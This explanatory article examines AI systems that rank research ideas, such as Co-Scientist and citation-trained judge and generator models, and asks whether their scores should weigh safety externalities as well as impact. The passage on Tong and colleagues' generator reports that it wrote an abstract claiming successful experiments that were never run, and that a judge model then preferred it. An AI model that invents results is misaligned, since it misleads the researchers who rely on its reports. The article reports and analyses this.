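# Should AI systems that recommend research directions weigh safety as well as impact?

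## What is a research-direction recommender, and what is a safety externality?

A research-direction recommender is an AI system that proposes, scores or ranks research ideas for people or AI systems to carry out. A biologist can give one a question about antibiotic resistance and get back a list of hypotheses, most promising first. In an AI laboratory, a similar system can pick the next experiment and start it. These systems usually rank ideas by their estimated *impact*, the benefit that the research will bring. Since nobody can measure that benefit in advance, designers use a proxy: the citations a paper will collect, the score a reviewer would give it, or the gain on a benchmark (a standard test of what AI systems can do).

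These proxies measure little of a project's effect on people outside it, whom a new technique may endanger or protect. A *safety externality* is a change that a research project makes in the risk to people outside it, for which the researchers neither pay nor are rewarded.

The order of the list matters more as ideas become cheaper to produce. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the cost of producing a raw hypothesis is approaching zero while the cost of testing one is not. They cite an estimate of about $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. Most machine-generated ideas will therefore never reach a laboratory, and the ranking will strongly influence which ones do.

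### From literature to ranked list

A research-direction recommender gathers literature, generates candidate ideas, scores them, and passes a ranked list to a person or another program. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that performs all four steps. Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, Google's large language model, and divides the work among several agents, each a copy of the model with its own instructions and tools.

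The scientist types a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints on methods or equipment. A "Generation" agent searches the web for relevant papers and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. A "Reflection" agent then reviews each draft for errors and novelty. A "Ranking" agent runs a tournament in which it compares two hypotheses at a time, simulates a debate over their merits and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises with a win and falls with a loss. Another agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues. At the end, the system writes an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses for the scientist.

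One test in the paper shows how much the handover matters. The researchers had Co-Scientist look for new cancer uses among 2,300 approved drugs, then gave oncologists its thirty top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. The oncologists chose five to test in the laboratory, and three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The oncologists made the final choice, but only from the thirty candidates Co-Scientist had ranked highest.

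### The main kinds

The earliest recommenders used only words that occur together and did not represent hypotheses. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to Don Swanson, who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining two bodies of literature that had never cited the connection. Later researchers automated the search with concept networks, in which each node is a scientific term and a line joins two terms once a paper mentions both in its title or abstract.

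In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) used 143,000 AI papers to build a network of about 64,000 concepts and 18 million links. Their benchmark, Science4Cast, gave each competing method 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet joined. The method had to rank the pairs by how likely researchers were to study each pair together within one, three or five years. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.93, which means that a pair researchers later took up outranked a pair they ignored 93 times in 100. For pairs that would appear in at least three papers, the AUC exceeded 0.995. These methods forecast what researchers will study, not what they ought to study, and Krenn and colleagues presented the forecasts only as a first step toward suggesting topics.

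The next version added a measure of value. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) used data from 21 million papers to train a neural network, Impact4Cast, to predict which unstudied pairs of concepts in optics and quantum physics would pass a threshold number of citations within three years. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 for most thresholds. Much of that success came from predicting whether anyone would take up a pair at all. When the test included only pairs that researchers did go on to join, and the network had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC on later years fell to just over 0.67. The network also ranked about 694 million unstudied pairs, and "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first. Gu and Krenn called this pair a very high-risk bet, meaning that the effort might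 be wasted. The pair came without a hypothesis, so readers had nothing to examine for danger.

Language models removed that limit because they can read and write whole proposals. A *judge model* compares or scores research ideas. An *idea generator* proposes them, and its designers often train it to produce ideas that a judge model rates highly. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built one of each in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Their Scientific Judge, trained on citation records, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicts which will gather more citations. Their Scientific Thinker reads one paper and writes a follow-up idea. They trained it to write ideas that win the Judge's comparisons, so its training doesn't reward qualities that the Judge overlooks.

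*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how closely AI-written research proposals match what scientists go on to do. It had AI agents write proposals based on the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, then compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach. This suggests that current systems are better at finding the directions a field will take than at planning the work.

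Some systems also run the experiments. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and revises its beliefs in light of the results. He counts his own group's Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose the experiments that would best distinguish them, carried them out with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Other systems work entirely in software. The AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana, for example, goes from an idea through code and analysis to a written paper. In a fully automatic loop, one program passes the ranked list to another, and no person has to look at it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a different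 arrangement, in which the AI continuously checks hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

Much scientific AI does not recommend research directions. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that people had already chosen. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, classes it as specialised scientific AI, separate from assistants, which respond to a researcher's requests, and agents, which pursue longer tasks. He adds that there is no sharp line between assistants and agents, and the same product may be used sometimes as a search tool and sometimes as a recommender.

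### Who uses them in 2026

The best-documented cases come from biomedical research. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how a team at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. The team had already solved this problem but had not published the answer. In about two days the system arrived at essentially the explanation that the team had reached over years of experiments. The microbiologist Tiago Costa, a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper, compared the help to starting a 100-metre race from the 30-metre mark. Because the team gave the system a problem it had already solved, the case is better evidence about the quality of a hypothesis than about the choice of a research direction.

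A second case comes closer to that choice. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a drug company, was looking for ways to dissolve condensates, the droplets in which molecules gather inside a cell. Co-Scientist proposed gluing the droplets together instead, which might keep the cell from reading the cancer-related gene MYC. The company's researchers had never considered this approach and found it attractive in principle.

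The situation inside AI companies is less clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into engineering and research, and describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. AI systems already do much of the engineering. The two best-known companies have published rather different kinds of evidence about AI's role in choosing ideas.

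OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' text. That fraction may understate the agents' influence, because a decision about direction takes few words. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though the company still called humans "central".

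Anthropic makes a bolder claim. It estimates that its model Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is one of the measures the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers all research and development, and leading a piece of work doesn't necessarily mean having chosen it. Outsiders can check little of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

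### Impact and externality

Tong and colleagues give impact an exact definition. Write $n_t$ for the citations that a paper $p$ gains in its $t$-th year in print, and $\mathbb{E}[n_t]$ for the expected value of that number. The paper's impact is the sum of the citations one would expect it to receive in every year to come:

$$I(p) = \mathbb{E}[n_1] + \mathbb{E}[n_2] + \mathbb{E}[n_3] + \cdots$$

In practice they stop the sum after a fixed number of years. Gottweis and colleagues used a looser standard when they asked experts to rate Co-Scientist's output from 1 to 5. An idea had high impact if it addressed a significant open question and could substantially advance understanding or lead to practical applications. Co-Scientist averaged 3.09. Neither definition accounts for harm to third parties.

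Suppose a laboratory alters a bird virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals. The question is important, the paper collects hundreds of citations, and the authors win grants and promotion, but the work also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people. The expected loss is one life, almost certainly that of someone who has never heard of the laboratory. Neither the laboratory's budget nor $I(p)$ includes this loss, which is a harmful safety externality. If the law made the laboratory insure everyone at risk, the externality would disappear to the extent that the premium made the authors bear the expected loss.

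Suppose another group develops a cheap sewage test that detects a new infection a week before hospitals can. The chemistry is routine, and few scientists cite the paper. Thousands of people avoid illness without paying for the test, and most of them don't know it exists. This externality is protective, but a ranking by citations would still put the virus project first.

Economists have long held that markets underpay for knowledge that benefits everyone. Tomašev and colleagues draw on that work to warn that an economy of AI researchers may need deliberate design for research in the public good to be funded. A safety externality is narrower than a public benefit because it concerns only changes in risk.

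The virus project is also *dual-use research*, which is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The same list of mutations could guide the design of a vaccine or a weapon. Similarly, a program that finds security flaws helps a system's owner repair them, but it also helps an intruder break in.

*Capability research* enables AI systems to do more, or to work more efficiently. For example, when Tong and colleagues gave their idea generator a paper on the limits of one method of training language models, it proposed a way to make the training explore more widely, which is ordinary capability research. *Safety research* aims to reduce the chance or severity of harm from AI systems, for instance by detecting when a model deceives its users. Some projects fit both descriptions. OpenAI, for example, argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety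 researcher.

### What is in dispute

The case for changing recommenders first depends heavily on whether they currently shift science toward capability research. If they do, leaving safety out of the score already affects the public, whatever the designers intended. If the rankings only reproduce priorities that scientists and funders already hold, there is less reason to start by changing the software.

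It is also uncertain whether anyone can recognise risk in an idea before the work begins. A recommender works from a title, an abstract and perhaps a plan, and the danger may lie in an unexpected result. Gottweis and colleagues evidently think some risks can be recognised early, since Co-Scientist's default criteria include safety, to keep the system from enabling "unsafe, unethical, or harmful research". Such a criterion can stop the virus project but does not move the sewage test up the list.

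A *safety weight* is how much predicted impact a recommender will give up to avoid one unit of predicted risk. At zero, the recommender ranks projects by predicted impact alone, and as the weight rises, safer projects move ahead of higher-impact ones. A scientist, a company, a funder or a government could set the weight, and their interests differ. In Co-Scientist, the user who enters the research goal can also adjust the criteria for judging hypotheses, so part of the scoring is left to the person who stands to get credit for the research.

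## How do these systems decide which research is promising?

Tong and colleagues treat the more cited of two papers as the more promising. Their paper, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, documents how they use these comparisons to train first a judge model and then an idea generator, so readers can see what the score rewards and what it leaves out.

### How citations become training data

The sum of expected citations that Tong and colleagues call impact may be infinite for a paper that people never stop citing, so they compare running totals. If $I_N(p)$ is the number of citations that paper $p$ can expect in its first $N$ years, paper $a$ has more impact than paper $b$ when

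$$\lim_{N \to \infty}\left[I_N(a) - I_N(b)\right] > 0.$$

In words, $a$ eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead.

Since nobody can observe expected citations, the training data use real counts. The group took 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subcategory, such as machine learning or the astrophysics of galaxies, that had appeared at about the same time. Writing $c_{hi}$ and $c_{lo}$ for the larger and smaller citation counts, they kept a pair only if

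$$c_{hi} - c_{lo} \geq 8 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_{hi} - c_{lo}}{c_{hi}} \geq 0.3.$$

A pair with 40 and 20 citations passes both tests. A pair with 40 and 30 fails the second because the gap is only a quarter of the larger count, and a pair with 10 and 3 fails the first. The tests left 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics and about 10% from computer science.

The definition covers all future years, but the labels use counts from about December 2025, so a paper from late 2024 had roughly a year to attract attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential work starts slowly, and a judge trained on these pairs will probably undervalue such work.

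The judge starts as an ordinary language model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and answers A or B. During training, it answers eight times for each pair. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The training method then compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so the method makes the six right answers slightly more likely and adjusts the two wrong ones more strongly, making them less likely. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing further from that pair.

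Citations appeal to designers because they are plentiful and free. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains an AI peer reviewer with a citation-based reward, argues that no other objective measure of a paper's later influence exists at that scale. It also concedes that topic, venue, authorship and the adoption of benchmarks all affect citation counts, and that training a model on citations and then grading it on citations is circular. A more important limitation for safety is that researchers who use a technique cite it, but people whom it endangers or protects leave no comparable record, so citation counts do not directly measure the effects on their safety.

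### The reward for ideas

The trained judge supplies the reward for the idea generator, which writes follow-ups to an existing paper, called the seed. Scoring a single idea is difficult, so Tong and colleagues have the generator write a group of $G$ ideas from the same seed and let the judge compare every pair. An idea's reward is its win rate against the others:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j),$$

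where $s(i,j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the seed paper describes a program that finds security flaws in software, and the generator writes four follow-ups. Four ideas make six comparisons, with these results:

| Idea | Beats | Reward $r_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: a tool that turns a flaw into a working attack | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1 |
| B: a tool that repairs flaws automatically | C, D | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
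| C: a larger benchmark of known flaws | D | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| D: a study of how long companies take to install repairs | none | 0/3 = 0 |

The training method subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, from each idea's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.37. Idea A ends up with +1.34, B with +0.45, C with −0.45 and D with −1.34. The generator becomes more likely to write ideas like A and less likely to write ideas like D. The danger of handing intruders a working attack affects the calculation only so far as it changes the predicted citations.

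Each comparison has exactly one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. A group of four excellent ideas gets the same total reward as a group of four poor or dangerous ones. The generator learns to produce ideas that beat its other ideas, and an idea can earn a reward without meeting any absolute standard.

In the real training runs, the generator wrote eight ideas per seed, and a smaller version of the judge, with 77.3% accuracy, compared all 28 possible pairs. The judge was prompted to pick the paper with the higher citation count, assuming both came out at the same time.

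### How well the judge predicts

Tong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the judge chose the right paper when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On 1,000 pairs kept out of training, the best judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% for the same model before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%.

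That lead is eleven pairs, and it reverses in computer science, where GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the judge 83.5%. Through its ordinary training, a general-purpose model evidently learns to predict fairly well which research will attract citations. A laboratory could therefore rank ideas by likely citations without building a citation dataset.

The judge also did well on material unlike its training pairs. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, all published after the training data ended. It reached 88.5% at predicting which of two papers had received higher review scores at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, though that test used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. It scored lower on biology, a field absent from its training, with 70.6% on 160 pairs of preprints.

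A version of the judge trained only on computer science papers still improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. Tong and colleagues conclude that the judge has learned patterns of scientific value that fields share. Since its only inputs are the title, abstract and date, it may also have learned the writing style of influential papers' abstracts, and the test cannot separate the two.

### Who decided that the ideas were good

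After training, the larger of the generator's two versions beat its untrained counterpart in 81.5% of contests, and the smaller did so in 76.5%. On seed papers published after the training period, the rates were 83.0% and 76.0%. Against three leading models of the time, the larger version won 54.2% of contests on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5 but lost to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

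Much of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. When Tong and colleagues repeated the larger generator's training with a judge that had not been trained on their citation pairs, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on those pairs added 8.5 percentage points on the first set of seeds and 12.5 on the later set.

Other language models decided all these contests, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on each pair, using the citation question used to train the judge. When the generator competed against leading models, its opponent was therefore on the panel. Tong and colleagues defend the panel because it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real papers report experiments that were carried out, whereas one abstract by the trained generator described successful tests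 on mathematics, coding and science problems, though no such tests had taken place. Gemini 3 Pro preferred it to the untrained model's abstract partly because it was "better-branded".

The choice of evaluator can matter a lot. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also trained a generator with a citation-based reward, then had three OpenAI models judge whether each of its ideas was impactful compared with a published one. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. All three models preferred the trained generator to the untrained one, so the evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

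Human experts only partly agree with such verdicts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 expert votes on research proposals, 14 language models matched the experts' overall preferences 59.5% to 72.6% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports weaker agreement for models from 2025, with correlations no higher than 0.35. Those models rated almost every idea as acceptable, while experts were harsh on weak ones. Language models also seem to favour machine-written ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts preferred the research questions that human authors had pursued, whereas the model judges preferred questions written by GPT-5.5. That bias matters less for Tong and colleagues, whose contests compared machine-written ideas with each other.

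More recent studies report better results for AI judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts. The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed with one another least. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), Tong and colleagues' own judge agreed with human annotators about likely impact in 46 of 60 cases.

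It is therefore plausible that people would prefer many of the trained generator's ideas, but that doesn't mean the ideas would work. Earlier experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues, which *IdeaTaste* cites, found that the initial advantage of AI-written ideas shrank once researchers carried them out.

### Where subject matter enters

A recommender can favour a subject because it scores ideas on that subject more highly or because it receives more starting material about it. Tong and colleagues took steps to prevent bias in the scoring, but their choice of seeds could still favour some subjects.

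To see how the matching works, suppose that a paper's citations equal $f \times q$, where $f$ reflects the size and habits of its subfield and $q$ its appeal within that subfield. Two papers from the same subfield share the same $f$, so the ratio of their citations is

$$\frac{f q_a}{f q_b} = \frac{q_a}{q_b}.$$

Because each pair compares papers from the same subfield, the subfield's popularity doesn't affect which paper wins. If every machine-learning paper had ten times as many citations, the same papers would win, though more pairs would clear the eight-citation threshold. The judge therefore learns which galaxy papers astronomers prefer and which machine-learning papers readers in that field prefer, but not whether machine learning deserves more attention than galaxies.

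How well the cancellation works depends on how finely the categories divide research. Machine learning is a single subcategory in this dataset, so it can include both papers on faster training and papers on detecting deceptive models. If machine learning researchers cite one kind more than the other, the judge can learn to rate that kind higher. Tong and colleagues admit that their categories are coarse. In one of their examples, the judge favoured one topic over another within the same broad field. It chose a method for training models over a method for generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant for longer.

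Kale and colleagues make a related criticism of the pairs. They argue that because the two papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, the judge may respond to the popularity of a topic rather than the merit of an approach. Tong and colleagues partly answer this with a further test on 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts, where training still improved accuracy by at least eight percentage points. The judge has therefore learned something besides broad topic, but it may still respond to topic when the topics differ.

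During the generator's training, the prompt invites it to apply a paper's ideas to other fields or to introduce entirely new problems, so eight ideas from one seed paper may belong to several subfields. The judge has to compare them, although each pair it was trained on came from a single subfield. It therefore relies on its general knowledge of what attracts citations, which matching the pairs by subfield did not correct.

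The seed papers have a more direct influence, because their fields are the ones the generator was trained on. Tong and colleagues trained it on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025 and tested it on 400 more from that year. They do not describe matching these papers by field. If they selected them by raw citation counts, large and fast-moving fields would have supplied a disproportionate share, which could reintroduce the effect of popularity that the pairing removed.

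Once the system is in use, whoever supplies the seed paper chooses the subject. A scientist who enters a paper on sewage testing will probably get ideas about sewage testing. An automatic loop that chose highly cited seed papers would keep returning to subjects that already attract attention, which could narrow the range of research.

Kale and colleagues built their system without matching. They sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, from at most 0.32 in the lowest to 40 or more in the highest, with the same boundaries for every subfield. As a result, an ordinary paper in a crowded area can land in a higher class than an excellent one in a small area. This has a limited effect on their generator because training compares several ideas for the same research goal, so any bonus they all share cancels out. The bonus would not cancel out if a funder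 used the same scores to choose between goals.

In its ethics statement, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that citations may carry biases across fields or topics, and presents its matched pairs and controlled tests as the remedy. It says that the data are public and that such systems should assist human judgement without replacing it. It also warns that people could use them to mass-produce low-quality ideas or commit academic misconduct. The statement does not mention hazards from the research itself, such as an idea that would help someone build a weapon. The misuse it considers would harm the scientific literature, whereas these hazards would harm people outside science.

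### Other ways to score an idea

Citations are one source of preferences among several. Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, takes its standards from written criteria. It turns the scientist's research goal into a list of requirements, such as novelty and feasibility, and uses them in its tournament. Each new hypothesis enters with an Elo rating of 1200. In the standard chess formula, a player rated $R_a$ has an expected score against one rated $R_b$ of

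$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}.$$

A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time. If it wins, its rating rises a little, but if it loses, the two ratings move about three times as far because the result was unexpected.

To save computing time, the system built by Gottweis and colleagues holds simulated debates of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability only for its leading hypotheses. It compares the rest in a single round. The system tends to compare similar hypotheses with each other and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions of all the other agents, so the standards used to judge the debates also shape the next batch of ideas.

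Co-Scientist does not use predicted citations to judge hypotheses, and the scientist sets the subject from the start by stating a goal. It therefore has less opportunity than a seed-driven generator to move a user toward a fashionable field, although Gottweis and colleagues warn that such systems could make research directions more alike. Safety is one of the default criteria, and Co-Scientist checks it in a preliminary way during an initial review, before a hypothesis enters the tournament.

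Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later had higher Elo ratings than the early ones. But the system assigns these ratings to its own output, and Gottweis and colleagues note that they are not based on any independent truth. When experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected by chance. The laboratory results with leukaemia drugs are better evidence, though experts had filtered those candidates first. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Co-Scientist's researchers intend a scientist always to stay involved.

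A researcher may prefer ideas that suit their own taste over ideas that win a debate. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers and three language models each scored the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. The researchers used a scale from −2 (strong dislike) to 2 (strong liking). *TIGER* trained a separate reward model to predict each rater's scores, then used it to guide a small idea generator.

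Taste is only the first term in the generator's reward:

$$R = s_{taste} - p_{faith} - p_{nov} - p_{feas} - p_{sig} - p_{coh} - p_{fmt} - p_{len}.$$

The penalties cover misstated evidence, lack of novelty, poor feasibility, low significance, incoherence, wrong format and excessive length. A second model marks the idea from 0 to 4 on each of the first five, and a mark of $s$ subtracts $(4-s)/4$ from the reward. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.5 and marks of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4 receives penalties of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 1. If the text runs to 3,000 characters, halfway between the 2,000-character limit and the length at which the penalty reaches its maximum, it loses another 1, and the final reward is 2.5.

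Gu and colleagues also had a model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it for taste, so that the generator would not earn extra reward for confident wording, polished descriptions or claims about experiments that nobody had run. Tong and colleagues took no similar precaution, and the invented test results in their generator's abstract show why one is useful.

The two PhD researchers' preferences were much closer to each other than to those of the language models. When the first researcher preferred one idea to another, the reward model trained on that person's ratings predicted the preference 76.6% of the time, and the model trained on the second researcher's ratings did so 74.7% of the time. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0% with their own model and 74.6% with the other's. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were much less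 accurate, and the worst predicted the second researcher's preferences only 45.8% of the time. Part of that gap may come from differences in input, since only the reward models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review.

The evidence that people prefer the resulting ideas is thin. In blind comparisons with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, one of the two researchers chose their own generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17. Chance alone would often produce results like these. In tests with one of the AI raters, removing the quality penalties hurt performance more than removing the taste score. The full system beat the version without penalties in 69 of 76 contests, and the version without the taste score in 51.

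The person who uses TIGER chooses the subject and also influences how it treats dangerous ideas. A researcher who marks down hazardous ideas will train the reward model to do the same to some extent, while a reckless or malicious researcher will train it to do the opposite. Gu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that people could align idea generation with harmful aims, and that the quality checks "do not guarantee benign intent or use". The formula has no penalty for risk, though it could include one as easily as a penalty for length.

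A fourth standard is what scientists went on to publish, which *IdeaTaste* compares with AI proposals. A language model summarises each proposal and each paper under five headings, including the problem, the motivation and the approach, and a second model checks which headings match. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction $p$ of human papers match another human paper under a given heading, a match under that heading has weight $-\log_2 p$. Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6, and a match on the approach counts roughly two and a half times as much.

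The benchmark also measures how well the 2026 papers match one another and uses the result as the human level. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the AI agents averaged about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Neither larger groups of agents nor more information about the field closed the gap. The range of subjects depended heavily on the instructions. In automated research, agents from one model with no assigned topic covered 36 distinct tasks, against 200 in the human papers. When the researchers assigned topics and let the agents read one another's proposals, the number rose to 192.

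Agreement with a research community is a questionable measure of merit, since an unusual proposal may be a good idea that nobody has tried yet. To check this, eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals and which were published papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, compared with 54 for those with one, and few of them looked like missed opportunities.

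However, the relation did not hold across models. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings from the reviewers. A recommender rewarded for agreement could learn to imitate a field's researchers without learning to do good research. It would also miss any risk that those researchers overlook. None of the reviewers' reported scores measured harm to outsiders.

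## Do AI tools narrow the range of subjects that science studies?

There is fairly good evidence that research using AI covers a narrower range of subjects than other research, and that ideas from AI agents are more similar to one another than those in human-written papers. The evidence that science as a whole has narrowed is much weaker.

### Papers that use AI methods

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared natural-science papers that used AI with those that did not. It covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

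The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to identify AI papers by title and abstract. They trained it first on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then on papers from a larger set of venues that the first version had identified. Twelve experts checked the results on 1,320 papers, with three experts labelling each one. The model's F1 score was 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods among them were tools for finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. Language models also appear, but the study mostly concerns software that analyses data rather than systems that propose ideas.

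Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations, and led their first project after an average of 7.33 years instead of 8.70. The advantage in papers and citations persisted among scientists with similar early careers, although differences in resources or ambition could still explain part of it. On average, a paper that used AI also received nearly twice as many citations a year as one that did not, so a judge model trained on citations could learn to rate research that uses AI higher.

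To measure the range of subjects, Hao and colleagues used an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Their embedding model turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers, and papers on similar subjects get similar lists. If each list $p_i$ marks a point in space, and $c$ is the average of $n$ such points, the "knowledge extent" of the $n$ papers is the distance from $c$ to the farthest one:

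$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert.$$

In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, compared the extents of the two samples, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine a sample's extent, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers spread across the space.

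According to the article's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%. This claim goes further than the measurement, which compares equal samples of AI papers and other papers. The total range of science would shrink only if scientists gave up other subjects to take on AI projects, and the comparison does not test whether they did.

Hao and colleagues also measured how much researchers who build on the same paper interact. Ten papers that cite one original form 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If that happens in nine pairs, the "engagement" is 9/45, or 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing an AI paper than among those citing other papers. Researchers built on a few popular works without reading much of one another's work, which makes duplication more likely. In the most similar pairs of papers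 citing the same original, usually neither paper cited the other.

An AI paper and the papers citing it covered, on average, a 3.46% wider range of subjects than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it. The narrowing seems to come instead from where scientists choose to apply AI. Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier citations or funding.

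The study is observational, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. It also leaves out computer science and mathematics, because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves. It therefore provides no direct evidence about the balance between AI capabilities research and AI safety research.

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) analysed 227 million works from 46 fields, including computer science. They had a language model judge from each abstract whether the research used AI methods. They too found that AI-based work concentrated on fewer topics. Both groups took their papers from the same database, OpenAlex, so their findings are not fully independent, but they identified AI papers in different ways.

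Both studies also relied on abstracts, which often don't mention AI even when the paper uses it. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE* and found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. The two studies probably describe research better when AI plays a prominent part in it.

### Ideas from AI agents

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers at a time and asked for a new research idea. The papers came from 155 research areas in 12 fields, ranging from plant genetics to supply chains.

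The experiment used five agent frameworks, the sets of instructions and steps that surround a language model. The simplest was a single prompt for an idea. The others were a system that plans in stages, a simulated conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, the idea-writing stage of Sakana's AI Scientist, and a reconstruction of Google's Co-Scientist from its published description. Tang and Yang ran each framework with four open models, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a small subset of seeds from 2022. They obtained 219,655 usable ideas. Every prompt included a request for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

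Tang and Yang used four main measures. Three describe the range of the ideas and appear in the table below, while the fourth estimates likely citations from the human papers with the closest embeddings. Breadth and distance from the seeds are also calculated from embeddings. With each list of numbers scaled to length 1, the distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = 1 - e_x \cdot e_y,$$

which is 0 if the two lists are identical and grows as they diverge.

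| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two texts in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
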